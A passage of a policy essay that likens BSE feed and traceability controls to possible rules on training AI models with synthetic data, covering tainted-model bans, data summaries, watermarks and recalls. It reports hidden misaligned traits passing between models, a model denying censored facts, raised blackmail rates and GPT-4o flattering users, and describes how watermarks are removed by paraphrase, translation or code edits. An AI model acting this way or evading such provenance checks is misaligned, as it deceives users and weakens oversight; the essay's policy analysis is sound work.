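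The main evidence was a risk estimate from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Ricci, Allende and colleagues (2018) set it out in *Updated quantitative risk assessment (QRA) of the BSE risk posed by processed animal protein*. They modelled how cattle protein might get into pig or poultry protein, which might then get into cattle feed by accident. They assumed that pig and poultry protein made up 0.1% of cattle feed and that up to 5% of this protein came from ruminants, so a tonne of cattle feed could contain up to 50 grams of ruminant protein. They also assumed that cooking destroyed no prions.

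They measured the result in units of the dose that infects half the cattle that eat it. All the cattle in the EU together would eat 0.05 of such a dose a year (range 0.00024 to 0.33). If small doses behave as de Koeijer and colleagues assumed, that is about one infection every 30 years, or one every four to five years at the upper end of the range. The previous estimate, based on data from 2009, was four times higher. EU countries found 49 cases of the epidemic type of BSE in 2009 and one in 2016.

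Ricci and colleagues also considered what would happen if abattoirs stopped removing risk tissues. Each infected cow that reached an abattoir could then cause up to four new cases. Because that upper estimate is well above one, BSE could have spread again. The low risk in 2018 therefore depended heavily on the rule requiring abattoirs to remove these tissues.

The 2021 easing came with strict conditions. For example, an abattoir that handles both cattle and pigs must slaughter them on physically separate lines to supply pig protein for poultry feed, and must test the by-products for ruminant protein. Hauliers can use the same lorry for different feeds only if they clean it by an approved procedure and keep a record for two years. The European Commission (2021) argued that no health reason remained for the wider ban because the industry had reorganised and better tests were available.

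Britain has not yet followed the EU. England and Wales consulted on similar changes between February and April 2025, according to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from Defra, the environment and farming ministry. Both governments intend to allow pig and poultry protein but will wait until Britain's agreement with the EU on food, animal and plant health takes effect, Black reports in *Pig and poultry protein regulatory changes delayed until EU SPS agreement in place*. Scotland held its own consultation on copying the EU's changes.

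In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a further change that would let the EU update its rules on BSE surveillance and risk material more quickly, according to the British Agriculture Bureau's *What the EU’s Food and Feed Simplification Package means for UK Farmers*. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal. Before it was published, the campaign group foodwatch (2025) objected that the Commission could redefine the list of risk tissues, and argued that BSE is rare because the controls are strict.

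A fall in BSE cases cannot show that a control is unnecessary if the control caused the fall. EFSA's model avoids this problem by estimating what would happen without particular controls. Its results support allowing pigs to eat poultry protein, but suggest that the EU should be very careful about shortening the list of risk tissues.

### Outputs of models that failed safety tests

An AI version of the rule on risk tissues would bar developers from training on the outputs of any model that had failed a specified safety test. Before making synthetic data or distilling a model, a developer would have to test the teacher model and keep the results. A company that sold training data would have to include the test results.

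Such a rule could have prevented some of the transfers that researchers have found. For example, Conmy's Qwen model passed its habit of denying censored facts to a Meta model. A few hundred questions would have revealed this habit, which would have been much harder to find in the training data.

The rule would have to cover everything the failed model wrote, just as EU law puts the whole body of a cow with BSE in Category 1. Removing only the harmful answers would not be enough, because Cloud and colleagues' misaligned model passed on its behaviour through correct mathematics solutions. The rule could therefore exclude useful data, such as translations from a model that fails a test for political censorship but is still the best one available for translation.

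Regulators would also have to decide how often a model could give harmful answers and still pass. Brain tissue is easy to define, but a risky model is harder to define because every large model occasionally gives a harmful answer. If the limit were 1% of test conversations, a model that failed in 0.9% would pass and one that failed in 1.1% would not, although the difference could easily be chance. A strict limit might exclude nearly every useful model, while a loose one would exclude only models that few developers would want to copy.

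Some faulty models would pass the tests. For example, a test without the right opening instruction would have missed the preference for wolves in Nief and colleagues' student model. Other faults might be found only when someone invents a better test, and by then developers may have trained many models on the faulty models' outputs. Regulators could then reclassify the data, but they would need to know who had used it.

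Safety researchers would need an exemption, since they use outputs from faulty models to build detectors and study how faults spread. The by-products law offers a workable template, under which authorities can let researchers use restricted material if nobody uses it for anything else afterwards and the researchers dispose of it safely.

Even with these gaps, banning the outputs of models that fail testing would be more practical than banning all model outputs, provided that testing is compulsory. If testing were voluntary, a developer could avoid the rule by not testing, and the least careful companies would have the fewest restrictions.

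### Outputs that pass an automatic check

A processing standard would allow developers to train on model outputs that pass an approved check. The best candidates are mathematics and computer code. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from accepted rules. For code, a developer can run each program on test cases and keep only the programs that give the right results. Such checks add information from outside the model, which helps explain why selected synthetic data can improve a model.

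This standard would be easier to enforce than the one for rendering. An inspector at a rendering plant has to rely on the plant's own records, because the inspector can't repeat the processing of past batches. An AI inspector could rerun the check on a random sample of the training data.

The checks have limits even as tests of quality. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement is true, but the statement may not match the question someone asked in ordinary language. Test cases cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. If a developer always tested a model's sorting program on the same ten lists, a program that only stored those ten answers would pass. A standard would need to require test cases that the model had not seen.

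Hidden traits are a more serious problem. Rendering killed most bacteria but left enough prions to spread BSE, and a check that removes mistakes may likewise leave a hidden trait untouched. There are usually many correct ways to prove a theorem or write a program. A teacher model's choice among them could carry a trait, and the checker would accept them all. Ordinary software could remove some of this variation by deleting comments, renaming variables and putting the steps in a standard order. Researchers could test whether that is enough by repeating Cloud and colleagues' experiments on code and proofs cleaned this way.

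The standard would also have to allow for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its failures as well as its successes. Under a rule that admitted only correct outputs, developers could not train on the failures. Regulators would do better to approve the scoring method and let developers use every attempt scored with it.

Most other writing has no equivalent check. A developer can use a second model to check whether a biography is accurate or medical advice is sound, but that model may make the same mistakes as the first. Regulators could approve new checks as they appear, much as the by-products law lets companies propose new processing methods. EFSA assesses whether a proposed method controls the risk at least as well as the approved ones. National authorities have two months for their part, EFSA has six and the Commission three. A total of eleven months is reasonable for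 a new processing method, but AI developers may replace their main model more than once in that time.

### A minimum share of human data

A regulator could instead set a minimum share of a model's training data that people must have written. Half would be a natural choice based on Turgeman and Tirer's results for bell curves, but nobody has established an equivalent figure for language models.

An average for the whole collection would also fail to protect the subjects most at risk. Suppose a developer collects 900 million English pages, 60% of them written by people, and 10,000 pages in a small language, only 10% of them written by people. The whole collection is still 60% human-written, so the developer complies. The regulator could set a minimum for each language, but the developer might then find it cheaper to leave the small language out.

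Developers could meet the minimum by adding human text of little value, such as old advertisements or thousands of copies of the same forum post. They would also struggle to prove compliance for recent web pages, because the share written by AI is uncertain. The rule would do little about hidden traits. At Google DeepMind, replacing the answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts raised the rate of blackmail. A rule that required half the data to be human would allow more than 50 times that share to be AI-generated.

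The line between human and synthetic data may not even be the right one. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, argue that the risk depends less on whether data is synthetic than on the assumptions behind it, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Transformed data is real data that someone has altered, for example by shifting patients' ages slightly to protect their privacy. It keeps any bias in the original and adds some error.
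- Augmented data fills gaps in a real collection, such as extra pictures of stop signs. It is only as good as the assumptions used to fill the gaps.
- Simulated data comes almost entirely from known rules, such as those of a game or the law of gravity. It can be very reliable even if nobody has collected any real examples.

Cofone and colleagues also discuss a recruitment system that Amazon trained on real applications, most of them from men. The system learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's activities. A minimum share of human data would not have prevented this, but well-designed synthetic applications might have.

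Their classification would be hard to apply to a chatbot's answers, which depend on unwritten assumptions. But it suggests that regulators should ask what the developer checked the data against, rather than how much of it came from people.

The evidence better supports a requirement to keep human data than a minimum share, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models did much better with the original text than without it. Regulators could require developers to keep their existing collections of human data and continue using them when they add synthetic data. This would be cheap, and inspectors could check compliance from stored copies. The rule would help only developers who already have such collections.

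### Access to human data from before 2022

Newcomers cannot easily reproduce the text that companies collected before chatbots became common. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare this text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Manufacturers of some medical and scientific sensors need that older steel because later steel is slightly radioactive. The date stamp on a web page is weak evidence of the page's age because anyone can change the stamp.

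Burden and colleagues think private collections give the greatest advantage. Companies that ran email, messaging or photo storage services before 2022 hold huge amounts of human-made material that was never on the public web. Established chatbot companies also have millions of users who rate answers. A newcomer needs users to build a good model, but it can't attract them without one.

Competition law gives newcomers only limited help in getting access to a rival's data. Under EU law, a newcomer would usually have to show that the rival was dominant in its market, that it was abusing this position by refusing access, and that it had no good reason to refuse. Such cases take years, and the owner of the data can cite privacy, copyright or trade secrets. Germany introduced a more specific rule on access to data in 2021, but it has had little visible effect. Small AI companies that depend on investors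 can rarely fight a long case against a much larger company.

Burden and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require owners of large uncontaminated collections to share them with anyone who can show a need, particularly newcomers, for a payment that reflects reasonable costs. A trusted body, such as an international organisation, could hold the data and charge commercial developers more than academic researchers. For sensitive material, they suggest federated learning, in which a model trains where the data is stored and only the changes to the model are shared.

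The case for sharing private messages is weak. People who wrote emails in 2015 did not agree to let dozens of companies train on them. Federated learning would reduce the risk of leaks, but a trained model can repeat passages from its training data. Published material raises fewer privacy problems, and libraries, newspapers, broadcasters and universities hold a lot that crawlers have never copied. Governments could pay to digitise it and negotiate licences with the copyright owners.

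The advantage of established companies may also be smaller than Burden and colleagues fear. Newcomers can already get a large amount of older text free from Common Crawl, and that text becomes less useful each year. Access to older text is not all that matters, since leading models have kept improving while training partly on synthetic data. Newcomers also have to pay for computing power, which a public archive would not provide.

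Shared access makes most sense in fields with little human material, such as small languages and rare diseases. It would also matter much more if a government set a minimum share of human data, because small developers would then need human text, and their largest competitors might own most of it.

### Limits within one model family

A complete ban on training a model on its own family's outputs would forbid reinforcement learning. A narrower rule could apply only to conversations and other open-ended text, which can't be checked automatically, and exempt scored mathematics and code. Hidden traits pass most reliably between models with the same base, so the rule would address the transfers most likely to go unnoticed.

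Based on Tang and colleagues' results, a developer who switched to an unrelated teacher model would avoid most of the transfer seen between copies of the same model. Switching would help less with traits that pass through faint clues in the content, as may have happened between Qwen and Meta's model.

But the exemption for checked outputs would leave a gap, because hidden traits can also pass through correct solutions. A better version would let developers use those outputs only if the teacher model had also passed its safety tests. The two rules would then work together, as the removal of risk tissues and the feed ban did for BSE. Both would still fail if the safety tests missed a trait that passed through correct solutions.

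The EU reopened the market for pig and poultry protein only after laboratories could tell the species apart in feed. Nobody can reliably tell from a short text which model wrote it, let alone which base model that model was built on. Regulators would have to rely on developers' own records, so the rule would work much better for synthetic data that a company makes on purpose than for text from the web.

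### Review dates

Rules on AI training could become outdated within a year or two, so an expiry date seems sensible, but the history of feed controls suggests that a date alone achieves little. Britain's first feed ban and the EU's ban of 2000 both outlasted their original time limits. The EU's earlier ban on risk tissues started more than two years late after repeated postponements.

The conditions that governments agreed in 2010 were more useful, because the industry and the laboratories knew what they had to achieve before the EU would relax the feed ban. An AI rule could set similar conditions. For example, a limit on training within a model family could end once an independent laboratory showed that developers can detect and remove hidden traits without knowing in advance what they are. Regulators could also tighten the rule if a trait spread through several generations without fading.

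Reviews would also be easier for AI than for cattle. A public laboratory can train two small models, one under the rule and one without it, and compare them within weeks, whereas no government would have fed contaminated meal to half its herds to find out whether the ban was still necessary. Small models do not always behave like large ones, so the largest companies would need to repeat some of these comparisons on their own models and give regulators the results.

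Speed is the remaining difficulty. EFSA completed its risk estimate in June 2018, but the EU did not change the rule for pigs and poultry until September 2021. A similar delay would leave an AI rule in force for models that most people had stopped using. Legislators could reduce the delay by writing the general duty into law and letting a regulator update the list of approved checks and tests. The Commission wants similar flexibility for its BSE rules, but foodwatch's objection would apply here too, since the regulator could also weaken the list quickly. Requiring a published risk assessment before any relaxation, but not before an emergency restriction, would make this less likely.

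## Tracing where material came from

The narrower feed rules worked only if people knew where material had come from. Nobody can tell from a carcass which farm an animal grew up on, and cooked meal is even harder to trace. Governments therefore began to record the birth, movements and death of every cow, and the EU made renderers put a chemical marker in their most dangerous products. The EU, California and China now have comparable AI rules on the origin of training data or the marking of model outputs.

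### Tags, passports and a database

The EU's system for identifying cattle has four parts, according to a European Parliament summary: ear tags, passports, a register on each farm and a national database. In England, a farmer tags both of a calf's ears with the same unique number and applies for a passport within 27 days of the birth. The passport lists the animal's breed, sex, age, owners and mother's number. It travels with the animal, and farmers report each movement to the British Cattle Movement Service, which runs the database. An abattoir may accept an animal only if its tags match its passport.

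If a farmer applies too late for a cattle passport, the Service can refuse it, and the farmer then can't sell the animal or send it for human consumption. Male cattle without a passport have no value unless the farmer keeps them for breeding, according to Bromley Council's *If you keep cattle you need to know about tagging and passports*. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in *Identifying and Tracking Livestock in England* (2003) that most farmers complied because they needed the papers to sell their cattle and claim subsidies.

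Britain had no such system when BSE appeared. Since 1960 farmers had recorded the cattle they bought and sold, but they had to keep the records for only three years, and BSE takes about five years to cause symptoms. They also did not have to record each calf's mother. Officials pointed out both gaps in 1989, according to evidence in the BSE Inquiry's *Cattle Tracking* (1999), and a junior minister agreed in April 1990 that farmers should keep fuller records for ten years. The Independent reported that the ministry rejected a computerised register, although Northern Ireland adopted one. Britain introduced cattle passports in July 1996 and a cattle database in September 1998, ten years after the first feed ban.

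### Searching for herd-mates and calves

When a laboratory confirms a case of BSE, officials look for the animal's herd-mates and calves. A minister told Parliament that cattle that ate the same feed in their first six months may also have eaten the infected material (Hansard, 1997). Calves are a smaller concern, but officials trace them because a cow may occasionally infect her own. The search now covers cattle born or reared with the infected animal within 12 months of its birth, and its calves born in the two years before it fell ill or afterwards.

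*Report on the epidemiological investigation of a single BSE case in Somerset* (2021), by the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), describes one of these searches. A six-year-old dairy cow fell ill on 1 September 2021, and a vet put her down the next day. After a laboratory confirmed BSE on 17 September, officials found 68 living herd-mates. They also found her two youngest calves, which the farmer had sold to another farm, and killed them on 30 September. APHA's *Report on the epidemiological investigation of a BSE case in Scotland* (2024) describes a similar search for cattle spread across four farms.

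| | Somerset, 2021 | Scotland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Herd-mates found | 68, all alive | 45, two of them already slaughtered for food |
| Herd-mates culled | 68 | 43 |
| Calves covered by the rule | Two, both culled | Two, one culled and one already slaughtered for food |
| BSE found in the culled animals | None | None |
| Most likely source of infection | Old feed in a silo | Not established |

The two searches led officials to kill 114 cattle without finding another case. Most of them were probably healthy, although the tests can miss an early infection.

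Tracing infection back to its source was much harder. On the Somerset farm, one silo had held cattle feed since the early 1980s, and nobody had ever cleaned it thoroughly. APHA thought a lump of old feed might have come loose when the cow was a calf. It rated this explanation very unlikely, but the alternatives even less likely. In Scotland, a previous owner had three cases of BSE on the farm before selling his dairy herd in 1992. Investigators could not find out where those cattle went, because farmers must keep registers for only ten years and the national database starts in 1996.

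Tracing can also stop meat that has already left the abattoir. In January 2001 the Food Standards Agency learned that a Scottish abattoir had slaughtered the 25-month-old offspring of a cow with BSE. The agency detained almost all of the meat, although someone may already have eaten the kidneys, Just Food reported.

### Where the records failed

The largest search began in February 1997, before the database existed, when the government started tracing cattle born between July 1989 and June 1993 that had grown up alongside a BSE case. By March 1998 officials had accounted for about 232,000 exposed animals, according to figures a minister gave in Hansard (1998). About 156,000 of these, or two-thirds, were already dead. Officials had culled another 66,000, and the remaining 10,000 were awaiting slaughter.

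The minister said that animals sold to other farms were especially hard to find without a computerised system. A newspaper claimed that more than 49,000 at-risk cattle could not be traced, according to Farmers Weekly's *Minister admits difficulties in tracking BSE cattle* (1998). The cull had reached 77,340 animals by October 2000, Just Food reported.

The database made tracing easier, but farmers sent it a lot of wrong information. In 2003 the National Audit Office found gaps in the movement histories of one animal in eight, and the current location of 2% of cattle was uncertain. In the early searches for the calves of infected cows, about a fifth of the mothers' numbers contained errors, some of them minor. Farmers reported a fifth of movements late.

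The form's design was part of the problem. A seller reported that an animal had left but not where it was going, and the buyer reported its arrival but not where it came from. If either forgot, the move could not be traced. Checking information as it was entered helped a great deal. A quarter of passport applications sent by post had a mistake or gap, compared with 1% of those made through a website that rejected incomplete forms.

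Some errors were deliberate. Cattle over 30 months old were barred from food, so a farmer could gain by giving an old cow the identity of a younger one, a fraud known as "cattle clocking". One dealer allegedly avoided reporting movements between ten holdings in six counties by linking them under an exemption meant for neighbouring fields.

By 2008, farmers had reported 65,722 cattle born after 1996 as lost or untraced, according to Hansard's *Cattle* (2008). That was only 0.17% of the 39.7 million cattle in the database, which evidently included many dead ones. But Defra's *Changes to bovine identification, registration, and movement in England* (2023) notes that the system still depended on post and manual processing, because only 9% of households had an internet connection when it began. Defra has postponed the system's replacement, along with compulsory electronic tags for calves, to mid-2027,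 according to Farmers Weekly's *Defra delays cattle traceability overhaul to 2027*.

### Papers and a marker for dangerous waste

Ear tags can't identify the parts of an animal once an abattoir has cut it up, so EU law also requires businesses to track the by-products. A business that sends out animal by-products must provide a document giving their category, quantity, origin and destination. The sender, the haulier and the recipient must all keep records. Each business needs to know only who supplied it and whom it supplied, and doesn't have to show its customers its whole supply chain. An investigator can trace the material by following the records from one company to the next.

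Because people can lose or forge documents, renderers also have to add glyceroltriheptanoate (GTH) to most of the meal and fat they make from Category 1 and 2 material, the two higher-risk classes. GTH is an odourless oil that animal fat does not naturally contain. Renderers must mix it in evenly, using at least 250 milligrams per kilogram of fat. If a dishonest trader sells the meal as harmless pig protein, a laboratory can detect the GTH without identifying the species the meal came from.

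The marker, GTH, becomes harder to find as the meal is diluted. Meal that is 12% fat contains about 30 milligrams of GTH per kilogram, but feed containing 1% of that meal has only 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. More importantly, a renderer can leave the marker out, and a buyer can't reject every load without GTH because safe meal doesn't contain it either. Ear tags avoid this problem because every cow must have them, so an abattoir can reject any animal without them.

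### The EU's form for training data

The AI document most like a cattle passport is the training data summary required by the EU's AI Act. Any provider that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market must publish one, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement began in August 2025 for new models. Providers of older models have until August 2027 and may leave gaps if they no longer have the information, much as 334,000 older British cattle were entered in the national database without a known date of birth.

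| Section of the form | What the provider discloses | What readers learn about model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details | Whom to contact about a fault |
| 1.2 Model | Name, version, release date, and any earlier model it was modified from | The base model, if it was already on the EU market |
| 1.3 Overall data | Kinds of media, amount within broad ranges, languages, date of the newest data | Whether the data is recent enough to include much AI text |
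| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, a general description of the others | Possibly that some are synthetic, but not which model made them |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Kinds of media for licensed data; names of other datasets if publicly known, or a general description | Possibly that some are synthetic |
| 2.3 Data from crawlers | Crawlers used, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Which websites to check for AI text |
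| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services | Whether the model's own answers might have come back with users' messages |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether the provider made synthetic data or paid for it to be made, and which models produced it | The names of the teacher models |
| 2.6 Other sources | Material such as scanned documents and examples labelled by people | Usually little |
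| 3.1 Copyright | How the provider respects requests not to use protected work | Nothing |
| 3.2 Illegal content | How the provider removes it | Nothing |

Section 2.5 could greatly help investigators trace a hidden trait discovered in a popular model. They could search published summaries for models whose providers named that model as a source of synthetic data, then look for models trained on the output of those. Section 1.2 would show which models other companies had adapted from the original. Providers must also link to the summaries of the models they name, where these exist.

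But investigators could not tell how much synthetic data each provider had used. The European Commission says providers need not disclose the exact mix of their data. For text, they report which of three ranges the total falls in, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. A company that added 100 examples from a faulty model could give the same answers as one that trained only on that model's output. Section 2.5 also does not require providers to give the date or version of the teacher model, although companies often update a model without changing its name.

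Section 2.5 also doesn't require a provider to name the source of every model output it uses. The provider reports a free, downloaded synthetic dataset under 2.1 and a purchased, ready-made one under 2.2, where a general description may be enough. Section 2.5 excludes the use of models to clean or enrich data, such as by captioning photographs. It covers the outputs of "another AI model", so a model's own attempts at problems during reinforcement learning may not count either.

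The largest gap is AI-generated text that a crawler collects by accident. The provider did not create this text, so it belongs in section 2.3 with other web pages. Readers would see a list of domains, but no estimate of how much of the text was AI-generated.

These gaps partly reflect the form's purpose. The Commission wanted to help copyright owners and others exercise their legal rights without exposing companies' trade secrets. It also hoped the summaries would help researchers study risks and show who had distilled whose models, but it did not design the form for tracing faults. Each provider publishes its summary on its own website, so the EU has an equivalent of cattle passports but not of a cattle database. The Commission requires providers to update a summary every six months if they keep training the model on new data, or sooner if the change is significant.

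A better form would have providers report what share of the data in each training stage came from each named model, in ranges such as under 1%, 1% to 10% and over 10%. They would also report the model's version and the dates when it produced the data. Providers could give regulators the details in confidence and publish less. They already have most of this information for data they make on purpose, so reporting it should take little extra work.

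### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets similar but less detailed requirements. Developers must publish a summary of the training data for any generative AI system that they have released or substantially changed since 2022 and that Californians can use. The summary must include the data's sources or owners, its rough size, when the developer collected it, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work.

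Developers must state whether they used synthetic data, but they do not have to name the model that produced it, and explaining why they used it is optional. Most large developers would answer yes, so the disclosure would do little to help a reader trace a hidden trait.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law at the end of 2025, arguing that it forced companies to reveal trade secrets and violated their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. The dispute suggests that companies would fight much harder against a law that demanded exact proportions.

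### Laws on marking outputs

Disclosure laws depend on what the developer knows about where its data came from. Marking laws are meant to help developers who don't know, by requiring the producer of each AI output to label it before it reaches the web. They resemble the rule on GTH more than the rule on ear tags, because only machine-made material carries the mark.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026, though EU legislators agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December. The duty does not apply to tools that help with standard editing or barely change what the user put in, so a paragraph that a person wrote and a grammar checker corrected probably does not need a mark.

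A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Its first draft, published in December 2025, said that no single method was good enough. It asked providers to combine a signed record attached to the file with a watermark (a statistical signal in the content itself), so that one might survive if someone removed the other.

China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and also put duties on platforms. Providers must add a visible or audible label to much of their AI content, and a hidden label in the file's data that identifies the company. When someone uploads a file, the platform checks for the hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If only the uploader says the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If the platform finds other signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected. The rules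 forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels, but users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label if the provider keeps a record.

A separate California law, in force since August 2026, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to mark their output. It does not cover text, so it is little help to developers of language models.

The main purpose of all these laws is to stop people being deceived. None of them forbids developers to train on marked material or requires crawlers to look for the marks, so a developer who wants to keep AI-generated material out of its training data has to build its own check for the marks.

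### How watermarks and signed records work

Researchers at the University of Maryland published the best-known method of watermarking text in 2023. Before a language model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. The division changes with each word, so readers see ordinary text, but someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green words.

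In human text about half the words should be green by chance. If *G* of *T* words are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2),

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. A passage of 200 words should have about 100 green ones. If it has 140, *z* is about 5.7, and an unmarked passage would reach that score only about once in 130 million times.

Short passages give weak results because the count varies more. Computer code and simple facts also give weak results because the model has few suitable words to choose from. If the only sensible next word is red, the software must either accept it and weaken the watermark, or choose a worse word. Google DeepMind's SynthID system uses a different method of choosing words but faces the same limits. Google DeepMind tested it on nearly 20 million chatbot answers and found no loss of quality.

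Software that makes a picture can create a signed provenance record, which states when and how it made the picture. The software also calculates a code from the file, and this code would change if anyone altered a single pixel. It then signs the statement and the code with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations support a common standard for these records, called C2PA. A C2PA record can also list the earlier files that went into a new one, as a cattle passport lists an animal's previous owners.

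A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. A dishonest publisher could sign a machine-written article as the work of a journalist, just as a farmer could put a young cow's tag on an old one. Signatures still help, because a crawler's operator could stop trusting a publisher after the first proven lie.

### How the trail breaks

A signed record of where material came from is lost when someone copies the material without the file that holds the record, such as by pasting a chatbot's answer into a forum or taking a screenshot of a picture. Many social networks also remove hidden file data when users upload images. A watermark in the words survives simple copying, but editing weakens it.

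In the Maryland method, replacing one word disturbs two tests, because the detector uses each word to check the next one. If an editor replaces 30% of the words at random, about 49% of the pairs of adjacent words stay intact. The 200-word passage would then have about 120 green words instead of 140, and *z* would fall to 2.8. About one human-written passage in 360 scores that high by chance.

False matches matter less when filtering training data than when accusing someone of cheating, because a developer loses little by discarding one human page in 360. But there are many AI companies, and each would have its own secret key. If the developer checked every page against 100 watermarks, each with that error rate, about 24% of human pages would match at least one by chance. A shared watermark would avoid this problem, but one leaked key would let people remove or forge every company's marks.

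Translation usually destroys a watermark of this kind because it replaces every word. Someone could ask a chatbot for an article in English, then translate it into Welsh with a program that adds no watermark. This weakness is serious for small languages, where machine translation may supply much of the text online and where the theory of model collapse predicts the most damage.

Models that anyone can download leave an even larger gap. The software that runs the model usually adds the watermark, so a user can switch it off. In an early version of the image model Stable Diffusion, users could do this by deleting one line of code. Researchers can train a watermark into the model itself, but users can often weaken it with further training. Even if the AI Act makes a provider add a mark before release, it cannot make every later user keep it.

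A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote something. Laws that require AI output to be marked will help developers remove unaltered text from the largest companies' models, which may be a large part of the problem, but not text from anyone who wants to avoid detection. Recognising unmarked text requires detectors that rely on style, which make different mistakes from watermark checks.

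The alternative is to mark human work and treat unsigned material as unverified, which is closer to how ear tags work for cattle. News agencies, libraries and camera makers could sign what they produce, and some already do. But a rule that excluded all unsigned text would exclude the writing of most ordinary people, who will never sign a forum post, and nearly everything written before the standard existed. Collections of signed human work are better suited to testing models and preserving rare knowledge than to replacing the open web as a source of training data.

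### Traces of a watermark in a trained model

A watermark can leave a trace in a model trained on marked text, because the model learns to use the watermark's green words slightly more often. Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria tested this in 2024 by training a model on watermarked answers and then counting the green words it favoured. With full access to the trained model, they could detect the effect even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Such a result would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

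This could help a regulator check a provider's answers in section 2.5. If a company denied using a rival's outputs, the rival could give an inspector its key to test the company's model. AI companies already have a reason to develop such tests, because they want to catch competitors who copy their models. Detection is harder if the inspector can only ask the model questions and read its answers.

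A company that wants to hide the source of its training data can weaken the trace. In 2025 researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere showed that rewriting the teacher model's answers before training could remove the watermark, and that a developer could also cancel it out when running the finished model. The student model still learned from the teacher. Rewriting could also remove the watermark but leave a hidden trait in the data, since Gisler and colleagues passed on a liking for dolphins through paraphrased sentences.

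### Recalling a model

Officials can recall a model only if they know it was trained on the tainted data and can still reach every copy. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw a version quickly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users too much. If people have downloaded a model, the provider can only ask them to stop using it.

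American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several cases where a company misused people's data:

- In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it.
- In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models that it had developed with its users' pictures.
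- In 2022 the weight-loss company WW International agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same.

These cases show that a regulator can order a company to give up a model as well as its data, but the precedent is narrow. The FTC acted because of how the companies had collected or used the data, and none of these models had picked up a fault from another model. The models were also much cheaper to replace than a leading language model.

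When more money is at stake, a company may have to destroy the data but be allowed to keep the model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files, but it did not have to delete any of its models.

Models trained on a dataset can spread widely before the dataset is withdrawn, as happened with LAION-5B, a collection of links to more than five billion images. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that it included links to images of child sexual abuse, and the nonprofit that had published it took it offline. The nonprofit released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. By then, people had used the original to train many image models and had downloaded those models to their own computers, and there was no register of who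 had them.

Deleting a model does not affect the models that learned from it, just as killing an infected cow does not remove its calves. But deleting every later model would be much harder to justify than the cull in Somerset. One popular model may have thousands of descendants, many trained on only a small amount of its output. Hidden traits have usually faded in experiments, so most of the later models would probably be harmless.

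Developers also have options that farmers did not. They can test a model without destroying it, return to a copy saved before it was trained on the tainted data, or try to correct the fault with further training, as Conmy did. However, nobody can be sure that further training removes a trait completely.

A reasonable recall rule would start by stopping new training on a faulty model's outputs, just as officials keep exposed cattle on the farm while they decide what to do with them. Providers of models already trained on those outputs would then have to test for the fault. They would withdraw any model with a serious fault and return to a clean version if they could. They would delete a model only if they could neither repair it nor keep it out of use.

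Developers would need to keep records of where their training data came from for as long as anyone is still using the model or training others on its outputs, and a company that closes should have to hand its records to a regulator. Britain's three-year limit on cattle records proved too short for BSE. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, points out that people judge evidence by tracing it to its origin, but judge synthetic data by how well the resulting model performs. A developer whose model works well may therefore see no reason to record where the data came from.

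## Testing feed and testing text

Records of where material came from can be missing or false, so governments also test animal feed and the cattle that may have eaten it. AI developers have a similar problem with text from the web, which usually comes with no reliable record of who or what wrote it.

### Looking for animal remains in feed

No laboratory can test feed directly for prions. Inspectors look for traces of banned animal material instead, even though very little of what they find could have come from an infected cow.

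In the older method, a technician grinds up the feed, mixes ten grams of it with a solvent and searches the sediment for bone fragments under a microscope. This reliably finds the remains of land animals when they make up at least 0.1% of the feed (one gram per kilogram), according to Ricci and colleagues, whose 2018 risk estimate helped to reopen the EU feed market. Smaller amounts can go unnoticed, including the half a gram per kilogram that a shared mixer could leave in cattle feed. The microscope also can't show which land animal a fragment came from, so bone from a mouse that died in the grain may look like banned cattle meal.

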